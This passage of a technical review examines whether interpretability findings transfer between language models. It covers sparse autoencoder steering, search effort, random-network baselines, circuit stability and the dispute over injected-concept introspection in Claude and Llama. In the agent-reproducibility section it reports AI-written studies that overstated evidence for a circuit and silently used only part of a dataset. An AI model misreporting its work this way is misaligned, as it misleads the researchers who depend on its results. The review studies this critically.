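This search was fair over strengths but limited over features. Wu and colleagues took the features and their descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website where an automated system labels features, and acknowledged that poor labels explained at least part of the result. They also picked the features that best detected each concept in a set of examples, but the score was no better, at 0.157.

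Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that a feature that detects a concept often can't make the model produce it. One of their features responds to the word "primary", but strengthening it a lot makes the model write "school school school". They proposed a quick test that strengthens a feature once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measures how much more probable its associated words become. They discarded features that scored low. The table gives the results for the larger model, Gemma 2 9B.

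| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only the best features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Feature selection accounts for only part of the roughly threefold rise in scores. At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement appeared before Arad and colleagues discarded any features. They suggest that their different instructions or different judge could be the reason. If so, the scores for LoRA and prompting might have risen too, but nobody reran those. Discarding features also removes their concepts, so the filtered scores cover an easier set of concepts than the others in the table. The cut-off for discarding features was also a setting.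 Arad and colleagues tried four, and at layer 20 the scores were 0.325, 0.373, 0.338 and 0.546 as the cut-off became stricter. In their reply, they make a good case that the choice of feature matters a great deal, but how much of the gap it closes is less clear.

Later work supports the general point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering towards it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching them to users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, and came close to the LoRA score. Adding Arad and colleagues' test improved their results only modestly. Prompting also did better in their set-up than in AxBench, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than one of Neuronpedia's descriptions, and it still beat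 sparse autoencoders. So AxBench probably underrated sparse autoencoders, but its finding that prompting steers these models better has held up.

### What counts as equal effort

If one team searched more than the other, having both try the same number of settings may not make the searches equally thorough, because that number can cover very different shares of the possible settings in each model. The largest function vectors that Da Silva and colleagues built used 1,024 heads, which is every head in Mistral 7B but only a fifth of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. Similarly, trying 20 layers covers most of a 32-layer model but only a quarter of an 80-layer one.

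Giving both teams the same computing time has the opposite problem, because it favours small models. For one task, building and searching function vectors took Da Silva and colleagues a little over two hours on a small model and six and a half on a large one. Equal computing time would have allowed about a third as many tries on the large model. Their whole search took more than a thousand GPU-hours, which a team attempting a transfer may not have.

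Neither measure includes researchers' prior experience with a model. Dodge and colleagues note that researchers have often worked with a popular model long enough to know which settings are worth trying, and that there may be no way to account for this. The original team usually has such knowledge of its own model, while the second team may have none.

A third rule is to keep searching each model until its expected-best curve flattens. This seems the most sensible of the three, since what matters is whether more searching in the target model would change the result. It can still go wrong when an effect occupies few settings, because the curve will often stay flat at zero for a long time before anyone finds one. It is therefore better to report what the search has ruled out. If $k$ independent tries all fail, one can say with 95% confidence that the share of settings that work is below

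$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

If every randomly chosen setting fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of settings that work is 14% after 20 tries and 1.5% after 200. Twenty failures therefore support only the claim that fewer than 14% of settings work, which is much weaker than the claim that the model does not have the effect.

The bound also applies only to the range the team searched. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that steering in the deeper layers of two models took more strength than the search allowed. Trying more strengths within the same range would not have helped. The paper also found that the similarity between a feature's direction and those of its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts how much strength the feature will need. The correlation is moderate (up to 0.55 in absolute value), but a second team could use this similarity to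 choose a better range before running anything.

### Whether enough searching can rescue any claim

If every failure can be put down to too little search, the original team can keep asking for more until something works. And something will. If each try has a 5% chance of looking like a success by accident, the chance of at least one accidental success in $k$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^k$$

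or 64% for 20 tries and more than 99.9% for 200.

One way to correct for a larger search is to raise the threshold for success. To keep the overall chance of an accidental success at 5% across $k$ tries, each try can have only a $1 - 0.95^{1/k}$ chance of one. With normally distributed noise, a single try has to score 1.6 standard deviations above zero, the best of 20 has to score 2.8, and the best of 200 has to score 3.5. This threshold is stricter than necessary when neighbouring settings give similar results. A team can instead repeat the entire search many times with random vectors and check how often the best random result is at least as good as the real one.

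The other answer is for the team to pick its best setting on one set of prompts and then test that setting once on held-out prompts. Because this is a single test, the ordinary threshold applies, and a finding that passes deserves to count as real however many settings the team tried. Wu and colleagues did this with their two sets of five instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen also held out a whole layer. They tuned their method only on layer 32, using seven of their eleven Stack Exchange forums, and then applied it to layer 17 as well, where the scores were also generally better than AxBench's.

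These rules should also apply to the second team, which could search for settings where an effect disappears and report only those. Psychologists have raised the same worry about replications.

Held-out data only protects against luck, however. If the score rewards the wrong thing, it will do so on new prompts as well. The right answers to new TruthfulQA questions would also tend to be long, so a bonus for length would raise the score on them too. That bonus alone raised OLMo 7B's score from 25% to 34%, although DoLa did not help that model at all.

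## When the original finding was an artifact

A finding can also fail to transfer because it was never true of the original model. The copying head from the colour lists might have scored high by luck, since the team tested so many heads, or because of the way ablation disturbs a model. These two kinds of artifact lead to very different results when another team tests the finding on a new model.

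### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The best-known demonstration of a chance artifact comes from neuroscience. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which uses blood oxygen to track brain activity. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They tested whether the signal in each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume) differed between photographs and rest, using a significance threshold of $p < 0.001$. They found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

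Bennett and colleagues had searched 8,064 voxels, so about 8 should have passed the significance threshold by chance, and 16 did. Requiring several active voxels in a row is a weak safeguard, because image processing blurs neighbouring voxels together, which makes noise cluster. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, nothing was significant, even at a threshold of 0.25. Every major software package already offered such corrections, but only 193 of the 260 relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one.

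Interpretability researchers run numbers of tests comparable to those in the dead-salmon fMRI study. At that study's threshold of p < 0.001, about one attention head in a model with 1,024 would pass by chance, and so would about 16,000 features in a dictionary of 16 million.

### Probes on random networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a deeper problem that correcting for the number of tests would not solve. They gave the language model BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on the activations could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

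Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so the activations preserve some information about which words were in a review. The probe, rather than the network, learns to classify sentiment from labelled examples in which words like "awful" go with bad reviews.

Méloux and colleagues propose testing every finding against the null hypothesis that random computation could have produced it. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ scrambled versions of the network and compares their scores $T_{\text{null}}$ with the real score $T_{\text{obs}}$:

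$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Researchers can scramble a network, by giving it new random weights or randomly rotating its activations, or they can leave it alone and shuffle the labels. These controls test different null hypotheses. The probe on random BERT would probably pass a test with shuffled labels, because random BERT's activations are related to the labels. Only a comparison with random weights shows whether training made a difference.

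They tried the test on three standard probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each.

| Probing task | Result against random networks |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, BERT | No layer is significantly better, although every layer easily beats guessing |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | The final layers are clearly better, even than random networks that keep the trained word embeddings |

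With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20. Trained BERT could therefore still be better than a random network on average, despite the sentiment result, and its advantage did grow in the later layers. More random networks would have made the test less coarse.

More flexible tools make the problem worse. In *causal abstraction*, researchers propose an algorithm, learn a map between its variables and a network's activations, and test the map by patching. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect match exists if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Random networks reached over 80% accuracy on the patching test, and randomly initialised Pythia models came close to perfect on the task about Mary and John. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem,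 but it also prevents researchers from finding anything a model stores non-linearly. Encouragingly, simpler maps were enough as training went on, so the complexity a match requires may be more informative than its accuracy.

### Features without learning

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the feature from examples of text, then used the description to judge which examples had the active tokens marked correctly.

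In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where a word got a new random embedding each time it appeared. A likely reason is that text is already sparse, because any one word is rare, and random layers largely preserve this sparsity. An autoencoder can then find features such as "the word *Tuesday*" in an untrained network.

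In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models and randomised the autoencoder instead. Working mainly with Gemma-2-2B, they found that autoencoders with partly random components scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

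The version that came closest to the fully trained autoencoder on interpretability and editing let its feature directions move during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start. This constraint is looser than it seems, because such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, while the best of Gemma's 73,728 random directions would typically reach about 0.09. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The detection score stayed at 0.70, the same as for the fully trained autoencoder, probably because with so many features, some will match any concept by chance.

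They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two set-ups, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of which were among the most frequent. The fourth kind recovered 43%.

Even in a model with no randomised parts, the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared. The others could still be meaningful, since there may be several good ways to divide up the same activations. But a team that cannot find a reported feature in a new model might also have failed to find it after retraining the autoencoder on the original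 model with a new seed.

### Interventions, scores and bugs

Experiments that change a model's activations can also produce artifacts, because the change can put the model into a state it never enters in normal use. Suppose the copying head adds nearly the same numbers to the residual stream regardless of the text, and later layers depend on them. Setting the head's output to zero removes those numbers and disrupts the later layers, so the probability of "green" drops even if the head copies nothing.

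Circuit scoring has a similar problem. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with ones from other prompts and checking whether the output stays the same. This also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, an effect that Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four common methods. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the usual score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 persistent cases they tested.

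The score can also measure something other than what the paper claims. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. DoLa's bonus for long answers, described in the previous section, was also a scoring artifact.

A bug can create a false effect or hide a real one. Jacopin's misplaced input made three rhyme features look active when they were not. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the steering code treated every feature as pointing the same way as its concept. In one test model the feature pointed the opposite way, so the code pushed the output into a range that the network cuts off at zero, and a real effect was measured as exactly 0.0. In a transfer attempt, this bug would have looked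 like a clean negative result.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They drew 100 random samples from each set of prompts, with repeats allowed, extracted a circuit from each sample and compared the sets of connections $E_i$ and $E_j$ in pairs:

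$$J = \frac{|E_i \cap E_j|}{|E_i \cup E_j|}$$

$J$ averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. At that score, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The circuits were less stable in the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters each, than in the smaller GPT-2. With newly generated prompts, the average rose to 0.79. This gap is puzzling because resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data. But the higher figure is closer to what a second team would see if it wrote its own prompts.

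Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average. Estimating the effects from gradients, a widely used shortcut, added noise that often raised the variation above the average.

Settings mattered even more. On the task of comparing years, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in a Llama model, with only 3 in common. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either one. The circuits for the task about Mary and John also varied a lot, but their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. Since none of them described the model well, we can learn little from the differences between them.

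*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general account of such cases. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that should answer questions $q$ about the network, and defines its error as

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer and $D$ measures how far it is from the true one. If several explanations share the lowest error, the problem is *non-identifiable*, and more data of the same kind will not help. The two copying heads from the second section, which can each make up for the other, are an example. Two teams could each find a circuit with one of them and conclude that the other team's result was an artifact, although both heads really copy. A new kind of question, such as what happens when both heads are missing, can settle the matter.

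An unstable circuit is not necessarily an artifact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the connections shared by most of its circuits for a copying task kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest, so much of the variation may lie in connections the circuits don't need. As a check, the paper applied its procedure to small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, and it did detect a difference. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if $J$ averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This seems sensible to report but too strict as a test of whether a mechanism is real.

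### When agents rerun the code

Some artifacts can only be found by running the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that checks interpretability research by running its code, and applied it to 30 projects. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure.

This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it doesn't estimate how many published findings are false. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and human researchers had produced the other 10. Many failures were missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, some of which later code had already fixed. The agents also checked each project three times, and a failure in any one run counted.

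A few of the individual cases are more worrying:

- An AI-written study of how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. The code had used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72.
- Another AI-written report said that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the task about Mary and John, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.
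- In a third, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.
- A human-written repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper.

The agents found 67 of the 87 problems human reviewers found, plus 51 the reviewers had missed. When Bai and colleagues took away the agents' access to the code or their ability to run it, agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

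Rerunning the acronym study's code would have given 0.66 again. The checking agent exposed the problem by following the written instructions and using the whole dataset. In general, rerunning the original code on the original data reproduces the original errors.

### Why a transfer attempt seldom exposes an artifact

An artifact of the method can appear in every model. Heap and colleagues' random baselines did well across a wide range of Pythia models, and Korznikov and colleagues got similar results from Llama-3-8B. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a direction from which a probe could read a prompt's cue very accurately in three models ($R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.97), but a causal control failed in all three. A team that repeated only the probe would have reported a successful transfer each time.

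The score used to compare two models can add its own artifact. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines CKA, a popular measure of similarity between two models' activations. CKA does not depend on the map a team proposes from one model's activations to the other's, so a team that cites a high CKA as support would get the same score even if a random rotation had ruined the map. In Pythia models, an acceptance rule that relied partly on CKA let through 12 of 20 deliberately broken maps. A causal test, which used the map to carry a change from one model to the other and checked its effect there, rejected all 20 and accepted the genuine map in all four settings.

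An artifact of chance usually disappears in the next model. If someone scanned a second dead salmon, noise would light up different voxels and the first cluster would not reappear. A researcher who believed the first result could conclude that the two fish process the photographs differently. The team would have to rescan the first salmon to see that its cluster was unstable. A broad enough claim, such as "some voxels respond to the photographs", would probably survive the second scan.

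The result of the example in the second section depends heavily on the kind of artifact. There we assumed that an artifact would reappear by accident 5% of the time, which is reasonable if it arose by chance. If the method itself produces the effect, it could reappear much more often, for example in 90% of models.

| Probability that the finding is an artifact | Before | After a successful transfer | After a failed transfer |
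|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact of chance (reappears 5% of the time) | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Artifact of the method (reappears 90% of the time) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

When a finding may be an artifact of the method, a successful transfer can make it *more* suspect. In the example, the second team would detect a real effect only 60% of the time, while the artifact would appear 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a successful transfer counts against the finding whenever the artifact is more likely to appear than a real effect is to be detected.

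### What a random baseline leaves open

A trained network may contain a learned mechanism even if the method used to find it also finds something in a random network. In that case, the method's score alone cannot establish that the mechanism exists. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both make this point about their own results, and the latter call theirs a critique of evaluation methods, not "a verdict against SAEs".

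A trained network and a random one may differ in the size of the effect, as they did for parts of speech and the locations of places. They may also differ in ways the score doesn't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In random networks, the features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The description scores didn't reflect this difference because "the word *Tuesday*" is as easy to describe as an abstract concept, perhaps easier.

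The strongest reply comes from causal effects. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labeled each feature with the next token it was most associated with, then removed the feature and checked whether the model became worse at predicting that token in particular. It did for 45% of the strongly associated features, but for only 0.5% of equally active control features. The labels therefore carried real information about what the features do, although more than half of them had no such support. All 16 artificial features had failed the original association test, so a test can reject every fake and still pass many features whose labels may be wrong. Some of those labels could also be correct, with the features' effects too small for the ablation to detect.

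For many causal findings, a random network is not a useful comparison. It gives "green" almost no probability, so no ablation can lower that probability by much. Random components of the trained model, like the random features that Jacopin injected, make a better baseline.

A random baseline can mislead too. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, 68% of pairs of random circuits led to conflicting claims, compared with 73% of pairs of discovered circuits. The random figure was lower only because a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches all 156 components in GPT-2 small, and so always leads to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, as noted earlier, random ones led to conflicting claims more often than discovered ones.

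## Detecting injected concepts: one finding, many transfer attempts

Researchers have proposed all four explanations in a dispute about whether language models can report on their own activations. The original finding was made in Claude, so outsiders can only look for it in other models. Some teams found it in those models, one found nothing in 400 trials, and others argue that the result is mostly a side effect of steering.

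### The experiment on Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can detect a steering vector in their own activations. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

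Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words, in much the same way as Maar and colleagues made their rhyme vectors. For "bread", this meant recording the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. During the test, Lindsey added the vector at one layer, from the line break before the question until the end of the model's answer. Another Claude model judged the answers, which had to meet four conditions to count as a success:

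- the answer claims that there is an injected thought
- it names the right concept
- it makes the claim before it mentions the concept
- it is coherent

The third condition matters because a steered model tends to start writing about bread anyway, and could then infer the injection from its own text.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was two thirds of the way up the model. Neither claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. When the injection was weaker, the models mostly denied detecting anything, and when it was stronger, they gave answers such as "I find poetry as a living breath". Most other Claude models did worse. Base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the *post-training* that turns them into assistants, gave false alarms at least as often as correct answers.

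The 20% is the best result of a search over layers and strengths, and with 50 words its standard error is about 6 percentage points, so luck may have raised it a little. But a reworded prompt gave 18%. That prompt also invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so the model could mention the word without claiming a detection.

Lindsey was not surprised that the model named the concept, because once the model has claimed to detect something, the vector pushes it towards that concept. The initial claim of detection is harder to explain.

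### No successes in 400 trials on Llama

The 2026 LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a transfer attempt on the largest open Llama model. The post uses this model as the closest open match for Opus in size, although Anthropic does not disclose Opus's size. The main test used layer 84 of 126, which is two thirds of the way through the model, the same relative depth as in Claude. It covered two concepts ("love" and text in capital letters), five strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials of each combination.

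None of the 400 answers met all four conditions, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. At low strengths the answers were coherent but did not mention the concept, while at high strengths the model named the concept but wrote little else, for example "caps caps caps caps". The author then tried more strengths around the point where the failures changed from one kind to the other, as well as layers 70, 90 and 100, again without success.

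The author concluded that the ability is not a general property of large post-trained models and, more tentatively, attributed it to Anthropic's post-training, particularly the assistant character it gives Claude. On this account, the transfer failed because the models differ. The post also lists reasons for doubt, including the small number of concepts, the reduced numerical precision at which the model ran, and possible differences from Anthropic's injection code, but it does not list the choice of layer.

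### The same model with 821 concepts

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested the same Llama model and found the effect at every layer they tried. Detection ranged from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30, and correct naming from 0.7% at layer 80 to 12.9% at layer 30.

| | LessWrong post | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 84; then 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
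| Concepts | 2 | 821, including Lindsey's 50 |
| Strengths | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18, then a finer search | 3 to 11, with results from 7 to 10 |
| Trials with an injection | 400 in the main test | 26,272 |
| Numerical precision | 8 bits per number | Not stated |
| Injection code | vllm-lens | Based on an earlier open replication |
| Scoring | All four conditions at once | Detection and naming separately; related words count as correct |
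| Incoherent answers | Count as failures | Left out |
| False alarms | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

The conflict depends partly on what "layer 30" means. Lederman and Mahowald write "L30", never a percentage, and describe injecting at "a target layer", so the numbers are most naturally read as absolute layer numbers. Layer 30 would then be about a quarter of the way up the model. But they don't state the model's depth, and they used the same range of 20 to 90 for both models they tested, as they might have if the numbers were percentages. If so, "L30" would be about layer 38.

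The post didn't test any layer near the best one, whether the numbers are absolute or percentages. If they are absolute, the post's layers 70, 84 and 90 fall in the part of the model where Lederman and Mahowald found the weakest effects. If they are percentages, layers 84, 90 and 100 do.

This could explain most of the conflict. If the true rate of naming is 0.7%, as at layer 80, the chance of no success in 400 independent trials is 6%. That chance rises to about 50% if only 100 of the answers were coherent. At a rate of 12.9%, even 100 coherent answers would almost certainly include a success.

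The best layer also varies between models. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Gemma-3-27B named no injected concepts at layer 21 but 38% of them at layer 37, about 60% of the way up. These concepts were also used to choose the settings, but the rate was still 33% on 100 held-out concepts, so the search for settings explains little of the result. Someone who had tested Gemma only at the relative depth that worked best in Llama would probably have reported a failed transfer. In Trott's scheme, the finding matches across these models on the functional axis but not the positional one.

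The number of concepts could matter nearly as much. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, sorted 500 concepts by how often Gemma detected them. Gemma detected the 242 easier concepts about 66% of the time and the other 258 about 9% of the time. Two concepts picked at random would both come from the harder group 27% of the time. Testing each one 200 times would not help much if the model rarely detects either. Neither "love" nor capital letters is among the 821 concepts, so the two Llama tests had no concept in common.

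The strengths are harder to compare because the vectors may differ in length. If the two scales are the same, only one of the post's five main strengths was in the range Lederman and Mahowald used for their results. They chose that range partly because detection there reached at least 25% at the best layer, so their figures are somewhat optimistic.

The difference in scoring also raises their rates. They instructed their judge to be "VERY lenient" and to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "cold" for "snow". They also left out incoherent answers, which raises the rates further. For example, if 60 of 100 answers were gibberish and 5 of the other 40 named the concept, the rate would be 12.5% by their rule and 5% by the post's. Their 12.9% is therefore not directly comparable with Claude's 20%.

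To decide between these explanations, one could test both sets of concepts at layers 30 and 84 with the same code and score every answer by both rules. If successes appeared only at layer 30, the layer would explain the conflict. If they appeared at both layers but only under the lenient rule, the scoring would explain it. If Lederman and Mahowald's concepts worked and the other two did not, the choice of concepts would explain it. If the post's code produced no successes in any condition, the next step would be to change its numerical precision and then the code itself.

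Lederman and Mahowald could first apply the strict rule to the 26,272 answers they already have, without running new experiments. Even a few strict successes would refute the claim that Llama 405B lacks the ability. Until then, the most likely reason for the zero seems to be too limited a search over layers and concepts. Claude may still be better at the task than Llama, but the zero is weak evidence of that.

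### Signals that seldom reach the answer

A model can also carry a trace of an injection that its answer doesn't show. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an earlier part of the conversation and switched the steering off before the model answered. With a plain prompt, the model almost always denied that there had been an injection. But when the researchers converted intermediate-layer activations into next-token probabilities, "yes" was more likely after an injection than without one. The signal peaked around layers 60 to 62 and dropped sharply before the output.

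Detection rose from 0.3% to nearly 40% when the prompt included accurate information about how a model could detect an injection. A team that used only the plain prompt would have reported a failed transfer, and the cause would have been a method mismatch. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues call the ability "latent" and "prompt-dependent" in their post about this work, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*.

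Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in Llama 405B, the model that had zero successes in the post. In trials where the model coherently denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in late layers. On factual questions whose answer is "no", steering mostly lowered the ratio instead.

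To find where the ability comes from, Macar and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released it after each stage of training. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, gave many false alarms and could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The version after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, was the first that could.

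They then repeated this stage themselves, starting from the fine-tuned model and changing one thing at a time. The score is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

| Training added to the fine-tuned model | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Preference pairs | +14.4 |
| Preference pairs, shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preference pairs, reversed | −21.8 |
| Preferred answers only | −13.5 |

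The contrast between better and worse answers therefore matters, and imitating good answers is not enough. This supports the post's view that post-training is important, but not its view that Anthropic's version is special, because DPO is a common method that Meta also used for Llama 3.1. The effect in OLMo was also modest. The DPO version both detected and named the concept on only 3.5% of trials.

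Macar and colleagues found features in Gemma-3-27B, which they call *gates*, that push the answer towards "no" by default. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates. Training a model to refuse requests seems to make it deny injections more often. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and successful naming from 4.6% to 24.1%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

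The post suggests that Anthropic's training may have weakened such gates in Claude. Unlike the bare claim that the post-training differs, this explanation can be tested. If it is correct, removing the refusal direction from Llama 405B should produce strict successes, perhaps even at layer 84.

### Does injection only weaken the "no"?

Most of these tests ask a yes-or-no question to which the model normally answers "no". According to the artifact explanation, anything that makes the model less sure of its answers will then make it say "yes" some of the time.

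Another LessWrong post, *Introspection or entropy?* (2026), tests this on 14 open models from five families. For each question, let

$$d = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

and let $\Delta d$ be the change in $d$ when the researcher injects a vector. The introspection score is

$$\Delta d_{\text{detection}} - \Delta d_{\text{factual}}$$

where the factual questions are ones like "Is the Earth flat?". If injection affects only the detection question, the score should be clearly positive. It averaged 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16.

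The score varied widely among the models in that average. It was 4.14 for one small Qwen model and 3.27 for a Llama model, but −2.79 for an OLMo model and −2.83 for another Qwen model. If we treat the 14 models as a sample of models in general, these four scores alone imply an interval of at least ±1 around the average. The study therefore provides little evidence about the average score across models in general.

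Its main result is that the more firmly a model answered "no" to a given question without an injection, the more the injection moved it towards "yes". To check whether this was a bias towards "yes", the author reversed the questions so that the correct answer was "yes", as in "Is the Earth round?". Injection then pushed several models towards "no". Some models did not fit this pattern, and Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question. Overall, though, injection made models less certain of whichever answer they had strongly preferred.

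Lindsey had run a control of this kind on Claude, injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But a control that counts answers can miss a shift in $d$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that injection raises $d$ by 4 on both questions. If the flat-Earth question starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to notice when counting answers. If the detection question starts at −5, it rises from 0.7% to 27%. A general loss of confidence would then look much like the result in Claude.

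*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found such a general shift in Llama 3.1 8B, where it explained the entire increase in "yes" on the detection question. The paper adds that the problem may not arise in a model as large as Claude Opus 4. Lederman and Mahowald's results on factual questions, described above, are evidence against a general shift in the larger Llama and Qwen models. The two LessWrong posts and the papers used different questions, layers and strengths, so it is hard to tell how much their results conflict.

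The 14-model study also injected either the vector for "oceans" or one for an unrelated word, such as "masquerades", and asked each time whether the model detected a thought about oceans. No model said "yes" significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question. The author takes this as evidence that the models don't recognise what is in their activations. That seems right, but a model that could detect a disturbance without identifying it would produce the same result.

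### Leaving the steering on

In a comment on the 14-model study, vgel, who co-wrote *Latent Introspection*, objected that the steering had been left on while the models answered. This adds noise to the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and a model may name the concept only because the vector is still making that word more probable. In vgel's own experiments, the steering is off by then, but the model can still pick out which of nine concepts the researchers injected.

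The objection is good, but it applies equally to Lindsey's main experiment, which also kept the steering on until the end of the answer. The study deliberately copied that part of the protocol. A method closer to vgel's would have tested better whether models can introspect, but it would have been less useful for checking whether Lindsey's result was an artifact.

Lederman and Mahowald found that switching the steering off at the end of the prompt, rather than continuing it, barely changed detection in Qwen3-235B. The model mentioned the right concept much less often at layers 50 to 90, but there was no significant difference at layers 20 to 40. Continued steering therefore explains much of the naming at later layers, but not the detection. Claude's best layer was also fairly late, so some of its naming may have the same cause.

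Two other results support this split. When Qwen claimed to detect something but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Its wrong guesses also came about 12 words into the answer, while its correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. If Qwen had recognised the concept when it detected something, we would expect its correct guesses to come at least as early as its wrong ones.

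A readiness to agree with strange claims explains part of the detection effect, but apparently not all of it. Lederman and Mahowald steered the models while asking whether *another* model had received an injection, and at many layers the models said "yes" as often as they did about themselves. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen also claimed in 29% of coherent answers to feel that it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Still, Qwen detected real injections at that layer more often than it gave any of these answers.

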